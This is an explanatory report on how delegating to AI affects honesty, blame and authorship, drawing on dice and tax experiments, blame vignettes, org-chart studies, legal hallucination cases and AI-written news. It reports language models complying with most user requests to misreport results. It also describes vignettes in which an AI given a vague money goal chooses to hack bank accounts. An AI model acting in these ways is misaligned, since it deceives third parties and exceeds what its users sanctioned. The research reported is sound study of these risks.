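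Participants may also have taken "maximize profit" as permission to cheat, since the researchers had put it on the dial. A third study makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In it, 390 people watched videos of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating before writing instructions in their own words. By their own account, they intended about 25% of their instructions to ask for some cheating. That is roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the 85% of people who cheated with the dial, even though the videos had shown them that cheating was possible.

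But that study also fits poorly with the deniability explanation, because ordinary language allows hints, and Köbis and colleagues had listed it among the interfaces that let people be vague. Maybe having to write a sentence makes people face what they are asking for. Participants also asked for about as much cheating from a human helper as from a chatbot, so the form of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it.

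Two other results count against the simple explanation that people delegate to avoid blame. The researchers expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more users when delegation was optional, but they didn't. Participants' answers about feelings such as guilt and responsibility also showed no clear pattern. The idea that people feel less moral discomfort when they delegate is therefore an inference from their behaviour.

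Moral distance may still reduce honesty on its own. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, which left them no deniability. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. If the result holds up, acting through a machine makes some people less honest, and giving it vague instructions makes many more people less honest.

### Who obeys a request to cheat

Human subordinates sometimes refuse to carry out a dishonest manager's plan. In the third study, 975 other people received the written instructions and reported the rolls on the writers' behalf. They could earn up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted. The researchers also gave the instructions to language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

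A fourth study repeated this with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human helpers fully obeyed about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing could cost them money. The models obeyed about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. In the dice task, the gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of helper the instructions written for the other, so differences in wording don't explain it.

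Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but general reminders about fairness and integrity reduced it much less than a flat ban on misreporting. The ban worked best at the end of the user's message, but a user who wants the model to cheat has no reason to include it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. Even so, a model that refuses an explicit request to lie may still be dishonest when pursuing a vague goal. The experiments with the dial used simple programs that could not refuse anything, so they do not show how a language model would respond to the dial.

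The tax study found that people wanted slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human helper. Outside raters could not see this difference in the instructions. The larger risk is probably that machines follow instructions more often than people do and are cheap enough to use all the time.

Delegation doesn't always make behaviour worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. The two results may be compatible, because cooperating in that game can protect a player's own money, whereas honesty in the dice task only costs money. Delegating may help people commit to a good plan as well as distance themselves from bad behaviour.

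### How observers divide the blame

Cars were an early subject for research on how people divide blame between humans and machines, because a driver and software can share control. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two studies from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the human less than the automated vehicle. After the 2018 Uber crash, people at first blamed the human more than the vehicle. Survey participants usually learn what the software did before they judge, but after a real crash that can take months to establish.

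Results from other fields are mixed too. In a 2021 study set in farming, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. Participants in a 2025 study set in mental health care blamed people and AI systems about equally.

To find out what affects these judgements, Carro and Lagnado wrote short stories about the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. British and American volunteers rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. In one version, a user called Henry Brown orders an AI system to break into the accounts, a case of misuse. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly" and the system chooses to hack. In a third, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the system picks both the goal and the method. In a further study, the AI gave the instruction and Brown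 did the hacking.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Human mentions a need for money, AI chooses goal and method | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Ratings of who caused the losses followed the same order. When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62, although the AI had done the hacking. In earlier research where one person gave an order and another carried it out, people generally saw the one who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as having little freedom to disobey, so they shifted responsibility back to the user.

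Autonomy can't explain all of the differences in ratings. The first story also describes Brown as a "malicious user", while the second gives him an innocent aim. The AI is much more autonomous in the third story than in the second, yet the ratings are almost the same. Participants may have cared mostly about who chose the crime.

Participants also judged people more harshly than machines for the same act. A human who chose to hack after a vague request got 94 points of blame, while an AI that did so got 74. Brown got 50 for making a vague request, while an AI that made the same request got 26. Brown got 49 even when he did little more than talk about his political ambitions, which suggests that participants were reluctant to clear the only human in the story of all blame.

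In one study, participants also read about the system's developer, which changed how much they blamed the user. When the developer had released the system despite knowing it could help attack banks, participants gave the developer 78 points of blame, the user who ordered the hack 88 and the AI 49. In the version with the vague request, the developer had skipped proper safety tests. Blame ratings for the user fell significantly, even though this time he had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping. Ratings for the AI barely changed.

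Describing the machine in more detail had a similar effect. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had made the vague request fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. A company could apparently shield the person giving instructions from some of the blame by drawing attention to all the components and suppliers involved.

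Together with the dice experiments, this suggests that people have an incentive to keep their instructions vague. A vague goal makes it easier to get dishonest results, and observers blame the person who gave it much less than someone who ordered the dishonest act. But that difference in blame might disappear if observers learned that the person had expected the machine to cheat. Brown's request looks innocent in Carro and Lagnado's story, and neither set of experiments tested a person who stayed vague on purpose.

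### When the AI is listed as an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organisation chart. This could shift blame further. A 2024 study by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In January 2026 the researchers gave managers from this group up to 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents, all with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that the drafter was ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and the rest that the drafter was a human employee called Alex, although the documents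 were identical. The final analysis covered 813 managers, who also each divided 100 points of accountability for the documents between themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

Across all 813 participants, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers assigned themselves about 59 points when they thought a tool had written the drafts, and only about 1.5 fewer when they thought ALEX-3 had written them.

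The effects appeared among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their org chart. Labeling the AI an employee lowered the accountability these managers took on themselves from 51 points to about 42, and raised the AI's share from 19 to about 27. They also caught fewer errors, about 30% instead of 37%. When the author was human, managers passed more accountability to their team, whose members, unlike an AI, can face consequences for a mistake.

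In an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles compared calling an AI agent an employee to "calling your spreadsheet Steve". A person's own mistake can then start to look like Steve's. *Adding AI to the Org Chart* (Krass) reports that one manager told the researchers that when something went wrong, people asked why an AI agent named Kevin had made a mistake.

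That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If 23% of the 813 managers came from such companies, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each supposed author. They differ from other managers in felt accountability only at the 10% significance level, rather than the usual 5%. The results for review quality and requests for a second reviewer are stronger. The study's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists three characteristics for balancing the groups, and having AI on a chart is not one of them. The companies also chose whether to list AI agents, so their managers may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, firm size or being in the technology industry reproduced the full pattern, and none did.

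BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, but does not mention that this effect appeared only in a minority subgroup of managers.

Among managers from companies with AI on an organisation chart, the share who asked for a second reviewer rose from 50% to about 72% when the AI was labelled an employee. Wiles told Dunham that they were "kicking it down the road". But some may have sensibly recognised that they had done a poor review. The experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and these managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance better under the employee label. Whether such requests help a real company depends on whether the second reviewer reads more carefully than the first.

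Not everyone thinks it is a mistake to compare AI agents to employees. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and humans responsible for oversight. Wiles wants every agent to have a human owner who answers for its errors. These positions differ less than they seem to, since both require a named person to remain responsible. The risk is greatest when a company gives an agent a name and a job title but makes no one responsible for it.

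### From experiments to workplaces

Earlier studies found that people who cheat at the dice task are more likely to dodge fares or use deceptive sales practices, which supports the task as a measure of honesty. But this doesn't show that a vague goal would reduce honesty by the same amount at work. The most a participant could gain by cheating was 25 cents, and no colleague or customer lost money. At work, the temptation and the chance of punishment are both larger, and a written instruction to a machine may survive as evidence.

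Still, people also give software vague goals outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing software designed to maximise profit, which urged drivers to move to create artificial surge prices. The software could have arrived at that method without anyone asking for it. This doesn't show that managers chose a vague goal to avoid asking, because businesses set profit targets for many ordinary reasons.

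The blame ratings are further from practice. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had done, but in a real dispute the user, the developer and the deploying company would argue over those facts. Participants also faced no consequences and did not have to agree on a verdict. Their answers are better evidence of people's first reactions than of what a court or an employer would decide after an investigation.

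The organisation-chart study comes closest to real work because experienced managers checked familiar kinds of documents, but ALEX-3 was fictional and the managers had no working relationship with it. A field experiment could follow people who are affected by the results. *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (Chen, 2026), a field experiment registered in June, uses daily records from individual ponds to study what workers do when an AI system's advice conflicts with their managers' orders. It will test whether the advice improves compliance or gives workers a justification for doing something else.

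## What does a signature mean on work an AI wrote?

The managers in the organisation-chart study checked documents that somebody else had supposedly written, whereas someone who signs an AI's draft presents it as their own. Readers may take the signature, or the byline on a published piece, as a promise of up to three things: that the content came from the signer (origin), that the signer knows what it means and why it should be right (understanding), and that the signer will respond if it turns out to be wrong (answering).

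How much each promise matters depends on the document. With a condolence letter, origin matters most, because the point is that somebody sat down and wrote it. With a tax return, almost all that matters is that the signer answers for it, and nobody minds if an accountant filled in the form. Readers of a scientific paper have usually expected all three promises.

When people write alone, the three tend to occur together, because most people come to understand an argument by working it out. AI drafting can separate them. Everett's mayor answered for a letter whose argument she had not produced. A student may understand an AI-written essay well and still mislead the teacher about who wrote it.

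People have long signed text that human ghostwriters wrote, but a ghostwriter usually has to question the client first, so the client needs to have something to say. A ghostwriter can also refuse, and somebody can ask them later why a claim is in the text. Language models seem to refuse less often, judging by the dice experiments. However, a human ghostwriter may have promised to keep quiet, while a chatbot can leave logs, as it did in Everett.

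### Whose name goes on the postcard

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) describes a July 2022 study in which 30 people each produced four postcards from an imagined trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 card, chose another from a set of three, and had to use the last one unchanged. They then posted each card on a blog-style website, which had an empty box for the author's name.

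When asked whom each text should belong to, participants mostly leaned towards the AI for the cards it had written. But for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author box. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people do not feel they own a text but leave the AI out when naming its author. Being able to edit made participants feel more in control but did not detectably change whom they thought the text belonged to.

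Thirteen of the 30 said afterwards that labelling AI-assisted text should be compulsory. At most seven had named the AI on any one kind of card, so at least six of the thirteen had not always named it themselves. One participant said people "would feel offended" if they thought the sender couldn't be bothered to write, which suggests that this participant expected readers to care whether a person wrote the text.

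A second study, with 96 people, compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Each participant received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time they picked the author from a list that included the AI, Sasha and their own name. Seventy-one credited the AI for its postcard, and 79 credited Sasha for the other. Participants also felt slightly more ownership when they believed the ghostwriter was an AI, perhaps because a tool has no claim on the text.

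Draxler and colleagues report the gap between 71 and 79 as highly significant, but the statistical test they name could not produce their reported value from those counts, so the gap is weak evidence that people treat AI ghostwriters worse. The difference between the two studies is much larger. For a card they could not edit, seven of 30 people named the AI when given an empty box, and 71 of 96 did when it was on a list. The studies differed in other ways too, but adding an option to a form is easy and may get many more people to disclose. Participants in both studies had little at stake, since they had not taken the trip and no friend received a card.

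### Less credit, the same blame

People also have a selfish reason not to mention the AI. In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), the ethicists Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that a person normally needs some effort or talent to earn credit for a good result, and AI reduces how much of either is needed. But carelessness is enough to earn blame for a bad result, and a person can be just as careless with an AI as without one.

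The group then tested this on 1,802 people in four countries (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*). Robin, a fictional character, publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post either benefited many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when Robin used AI than when Robin wrote by hand.

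| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −19 | −4 (not significant) | +11 | +13 |
| US | −25 | −7 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |
| China | −12 | −7 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting, but participants also gave Robin about 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. People apparently give credit for the work that went into the earlier writing.

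Robin got more blame than credit in every condition, including the one without AI, so AI does not explain all of the asymmetry. Earp and colleagues also caution that people rated credit and blame on separate scales, which may not be comparable. The firmer result is that using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not reduce the blame in any of them.

In the hacking stories in the previous section, people blamed a user less if the AI had chosen the crime. The result here may differ because the AI in those stories carried out the harmful act itself, whereas Robin decided to publish. Signing may have a similar effect to Robin's decision, because it gives observers a human act to blame.

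On these numbers, Robin does best by not mentioning the model. If the post helps people, Robin gets 12 to 25 points more credit by staying silent, and if it hurts people, admitting to using AI doesn't reduce the blame. Earp and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from disclosing that they used AI. The experiment did not test what happens if Robin hides the model and gets caught, which would presumably be worse for Robin than admitting it.

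### When the draft changes the signer's mind

A signer might reply, much as Bellingham's mayor did, that they read the draft and agreed with it, so it expresses their view wherever it came from. But reading the draft can also be what leads them to agree.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment on this, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, those who wrote without that assistant were about as likely to say that social media is good for society as to say that it is not (33%). Among those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said that it is good.

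A larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed in March 2026. In two experiments, a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons. Some received AI autocomplete suggestions slanted towards one answer, and their attitudes in a survey afterwards moved towards that answer. Most did not notice the slant or its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Showing people similar arguments as ordinary text moved them less, so writing with the suggestions seems to add to the effect.

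*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing alone search their memory for things to say, but when an AI suggests text as they write, they judge and elaborate on its suggestions instead. A writer who does this may never think of an objection that would have occurred to them without the suggestions, and may then honestly report agreeing with the result.

Speechwriters and newspaper columns change minds too, and someone persuaded by a good argument still holds the view, but one model can push a very large number of writers in the same direction. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the 2026 study, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The shift would have to last until polling day, but the experiments measured it straight after the writing task. For a signature,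 though, the immediate effect is enough, since people usually sign soon after reading the draft.

### Authors of a proof they did not think of

Scientific journals have rules about who counts as an author, partly because of past abuses such as ghostwriting in medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria Draxler and colleagues summarise, requires an author to have contributed significantly to conceiving the work or analysing its data, drafted or critically revised it, approved the final version, and taken responsibility for all of it. A language model can now do much of the first two. It can also write a sentence accepting responsibility, but it has no job, licence or reputation to lose if the paper is wrong.

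When a few researchers listed AI systems as authors, *Nature* and other publishers discouraged or prohibited the practice and told researchers to describe the tools in the paper instead. Keeping AI systems off the author list protects readers, because a human author could otherwise blame an error on a co-author that nobody can punish.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) says that authors may use it in 2027 if they disclose it and remain fully responsible, but they still can't list an AI as an author.

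*Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model*, a computer science paper from November 2026, includes a brief disclosure naming four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its authors state that they used the models for "writing assistance", checked everything and "take full responsibility". A reader learns who will answer for the paper, but not which passages the models affected.

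Another paper from the same month is much more open about its origin. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted a method that always finds one in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Existing methods either relied on random choices or fell just short of linear time. On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, presented a linear-time method that uses no randomness. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and says his wife spent about two years on it.

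Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the work, simplified it and made it clearer. By signing the paper, they therefore do not claim the main ideas, but they do promise that they will answer for it and presumably that they understand it, since it is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it. They might well meet the medical editors' criteria, which count critical revision, though those criteria do not bind computer scientists. However, someone who sees only the title on a CV would probably assume that the three had solved the problem themselves.

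For some proofs, readers no longer need a person to vouch that the result is correct. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of another famous conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson writes that this certifies the proofs well beyond what journals normally demand. When software can check a proof this thoroughly, understanding is the most useful thing a human author can add.

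### Twenty minutes on camera

The 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has rules meant to test for that understanding. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The committee feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre work from people unfamiliar with the field's standards, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

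The STOC call for papers requires all authors to be human and to disclose any substantial use of AI, though not light copy-editing. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions carry the authors' names because people should be willing to stand behind their work and because names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Submissions are also public, which gives authors a reason not to send in a rushed draft and lets reviewers use AI without leaking anything confidential.

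Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result and the ideas behind it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The committee calls the policies experiments, and the early evidence on submission volume is discouraging. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but the STOC submissions list shows 1,665. The limit on submissions per author may have kept the total from going higher, but it does little about a surge in the number of authors.

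The video should catch authors who can't follow their own paper at all. It is less likely to catch those who rehearse a script that an AI wrote, because a recorded talk cannot show how the speaker handles questions. It also tests only one author's understanding, even if the paper lists five. A live conversation would be a better test and could take less time. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes would take almost 700 hours, while questioning one author of each paper for ten minutes would take about 280. Scheduling the calls would be tedious, but the committee could limit them to papers it was inclined to accept.

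### An invented citation, from prompt to sanction

Lawyers make a more formal promise when they sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule applies regardless of who wrote the document, and junior lawyers have long drafted papers for senior ones to sign.

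An innocent request, such as asking a chatbot to strengthen an argument, can produce an invented citation. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and legal citations have a rigid form that is easy to imitate: two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. Unless the system looks the case up, it may produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that never existed, or attach an invented quotation to a real one.

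In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for citing authorities he had not personally read and verified. It did not object to his using AI. The lawyer had drafted his briefs in an employment dispute, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and run the result through other AI tools to check for errors, then filed it without reading it through. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and a few of the cases he cited did not exist. The court also ordered him to give his client a copy of the ruling and had its clerk send one to the state bar.

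The signature had misled the lawyers on both sides, including the side that signed. The court refused to award the opposing lawyers their costs, partly because they had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court.

A signer may also be unaware that an AI was involved. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from a large firm over invented citations in a prison case. Only one had used ChatGPT. The other two had their names on the filings and had not checked the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines had not been enough to deter others.

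Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches AI and law in Paris, collects such rulings in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody caught. In about May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The growth may reflect more use of AI, more careful checking by courts and opponents, or a more complete database, but it does show that sanctions have not ended the practice.

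Many of the signers are not lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the database for Stanford Law School in 2025 and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases. Rule 11 applies to them too, but someone who can't afford a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, let alone judge whether it supports their argument. By signing, they promise to answer for a text they have little ability to check, which puts them closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than a lawyer who could have checked it but didn't.

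Judges have also signed such texts. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion containing invented quotations in a dispute between a drug company and its shareholders. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people unconnected to the case. When the state's lawyers asked Wingate for an explanation, he called the errors clerical and declined to say more.

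Both judges explained what had happened in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, so people in court take the signature as a promise that the judge has read the reasons and agrees with them, not that the judge wrote them. A lawyer who breaks the equivalent promise can be fined the same month, but federal judges have life tenure, and these two explained themselves only when a senator asked.

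### Is it enough to answer for the text?

On one view, a signer who checks a text and accepts the consequences owes the reader nothing more. The court in *Noland* came close to this view. It suits documents that readers use mainly for their content, since a legal argument or a proof is equally sound whoever drafted it. If Earp and colleagues' participants are typical, requiring a label on every AI-assisted document would also penalise people who honestly disclose their AI use, while those who stay silent would keep their credit.

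But a promise to answer for the work helps only if somebody finds the problem. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* had strong reasons to look for mistakes and still missed 21 false quotations. Most readers of a letter or an opinion piece have less reason to check and are less skilled at it. A fine also does little to help a client whose case has already suffered.

Readers can also be misled even when every sentence is accurate, because they use texts as evidence about the person who signed. A congressman judges from a mayor's letter how much the mayor cares, and a university judges from a job candidate's paper how the candidate thinks. That may be why the Bellingham resident felt dismissed by the city's reply about snowplows, whether or not the reply was accurate.

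Whether an unlabelled text deceives people therefore depends on who they assume wrote it, and such assumptions change. Few listeners believe a president writes every speech. If everyone came to expect AI drafts, an unlabelled letter would mislead hardly anyone, but readers would also learn less about the sender from it, and people who wrote their own letters would find it harder to show that they had.

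Answering for the text seems to be enough when readers need only the content and can realistically check it or get redress. When they are judging the signer's effort, beliefs or ability, the signer should also tell them about the AI's role. The spanning-tree paper does this in a couple of sentences. Most people probably won't volunteer this information as long as they get less credit for doing so, which is a good argument for rules like STOC's. Where disclosure is compulsory, a signer who leaves out the AI makes a false statement and has to answer for that too.

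## Who stands behind a news article that an AI wrote?

A byline commits the person named to less than a signature does, because several people usually handle a news article before it is published. A reporter gathers the facts, an editor changes the text and decides whether to run it, and the publisher faces the lawsuit if the article defames somebody. A language model can now do the writing between the reporting and the editing. Since August 2026, EU law has required publishers to label AI-written articles on matters of public interest, unless somebody has checked the text and somebody takes responsibility for it.

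### From announcement to byline

News articles often start with material that somebody else supplied, such as a press release, the minutes of a council meeting or a weather forecast, and an AI may have written that material too. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, examined releases on PR Newswire, the largest distributor of press releases in the US. Pangram's *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases from June 2026 contained AI text, roughly double the share a year earlier.

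GBH's *Local Gannett owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025) describes Espresso, an AI tool that the newspaper chain Gannett uses near Boston to draft articles from community announcements. A reporter who used the tool had several bylines on the papers' websites. One of the editors explained the tool to readers in a separate article, which he wrote himself.

Next, somebody should compare the draft with the source material, call people to confirm the details and correct any errors. Whether the person named in the byline is a front depends largely on this step. A reporter who only pasted in the announcement and filed the output has contributed little more than a name, while one who chose the announcement, phoned the organiser and fixed the draft has done a reporter's job with a new tool.

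Large newsrooms also make this mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of such failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a quotation that The New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. The quotation was an AI's summary of his views, in words he had not used.

### Labelled machines, real names and invented reporters

Some publishers tell readers when software produced an item, as the American chain Advance Publications does for weather reports. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found that Pangram's AI detector flagged 81% of Advance's weather coverage. Readers lose little when software writes a weather report, because the forecast comes from measurements, nobody reads it to learn what a reporter thinks, and the chain is easy to find if the forecast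 is wrong.

Publishing an AI-drafted article under a real person's name without disclosing the AI's role misleads readers about who wrote it, but at least leaves a person who can answer for it. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, against the site's rules.

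Readers have nobody to ask about an article when its named reporter is invented. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist. The portrait of one, Drew Ortiz, was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, replied that the reviews came from a contractor, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans had written them under pen names. Futurism's sources said that AI had produced some of the text. Arena deleted the reviews and ended the contract. A reader with a complaint about one of Ortiz's reviews would have had to trace it through the magazine and the contractor to unnamed writers.

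In 2025 a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard deceived Wired, Business Insider and other outlets, which published her articles and later withdrew them. According to Wired, two AI detectors rated her article about weddings held inside video games as likely to be human-written, but she could not provide the details its payment system needed. The editors then looked more closely at the story and concluded that it was an AI fabrication. More recently, Tobitt reports, the Mississippi Free Press found out in much the same way that one of its columnists was fake, when an invoice arrived under a different name. Paying these writers was a better check than editing them because the money had to go to a real person.

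Wired answered for the article. It published an account of what happened and admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or a second edit by a senior editor. Whoever was behind the name Blanchard lost a fee.

Sometimes a whole newspaper is invented. Russell and colleagues found an outlet called Argonaut where Pangram labelled every article as AI-generated and the bylines belonged to AI personas. The researchers could find no details about its staff.

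### One article in eleven

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how much AI text newspapers print. To estimate the amount, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram splits each article into segments, estimates how likely an AI is to have written each one, and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed. The researchers also examined opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal.

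| Articles from summer 2025 | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| News at the three national papers | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces at the same three papers | 4.6% |

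AI use varies widely among small papers. At half of those with a circulation below 100,000, Pangram flagged less than 3% of the articles, but a minority used AI heavily and raised the group's average to 8.5%. The share of flagged articles also seems to depend on ownership and subject. It was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. It was about 16% in science and technology but only 4% in coverage of war and conflict.

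Opinion pieces at the three national papers were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged. The ratio was about ten at the Post and 1.6 at the Times. Guests, including a former senator, a retired general and several chief executives, wrote most of the flagged pieces. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of veteran columnists' work.

In some of these cases the AI may have replaced or helped a speechwriter, and the guest may have held the opinion for years. In others the guest may have supplied only a topic and a title. Pangram labelled nearly nine in ten of the flagged opinion pieces "mixed", which is consistent with both possibilities.

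The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven mentioned it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two prohibited it, although Pangram had flagged an article from each of those two.

The researchers looked more closely at ten reporters who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of what they had published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but 40% of their articles from 2025. For the heaviest user, it flagged 519 of 576 articles. None of the ten told readers about any AI use. The researchers wrote to those whose addresses they could find, and nobody replied. This group is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, since the researchers picked reporters who had flagged articles. But all ten had real names, and nine had about a decade or more of experience.

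The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the others. The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. One newspaper's article about its own history said the paper was printed five days a week, when it is printed twice a week.

This doesn't prove that AI caused eight times as many errors, because the papers that use AI most may also have the fewest editors and more errors than average in their human-written articles. It would be fairer to compare AI and human articles from the same newsroom. But anyone working at that newspaper knows how often it prints, so it is hard to believe that anyone on staff read the article with any care before it ran.

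### What the detector can and cannot support

Pangram flagged 17,059 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, far more than false alarms can explain. It flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the newspaper articles. The margin is smaller for news at the three national papers, where Pangram flagged 0.7% of articles, about seven times the false-alarm rate.

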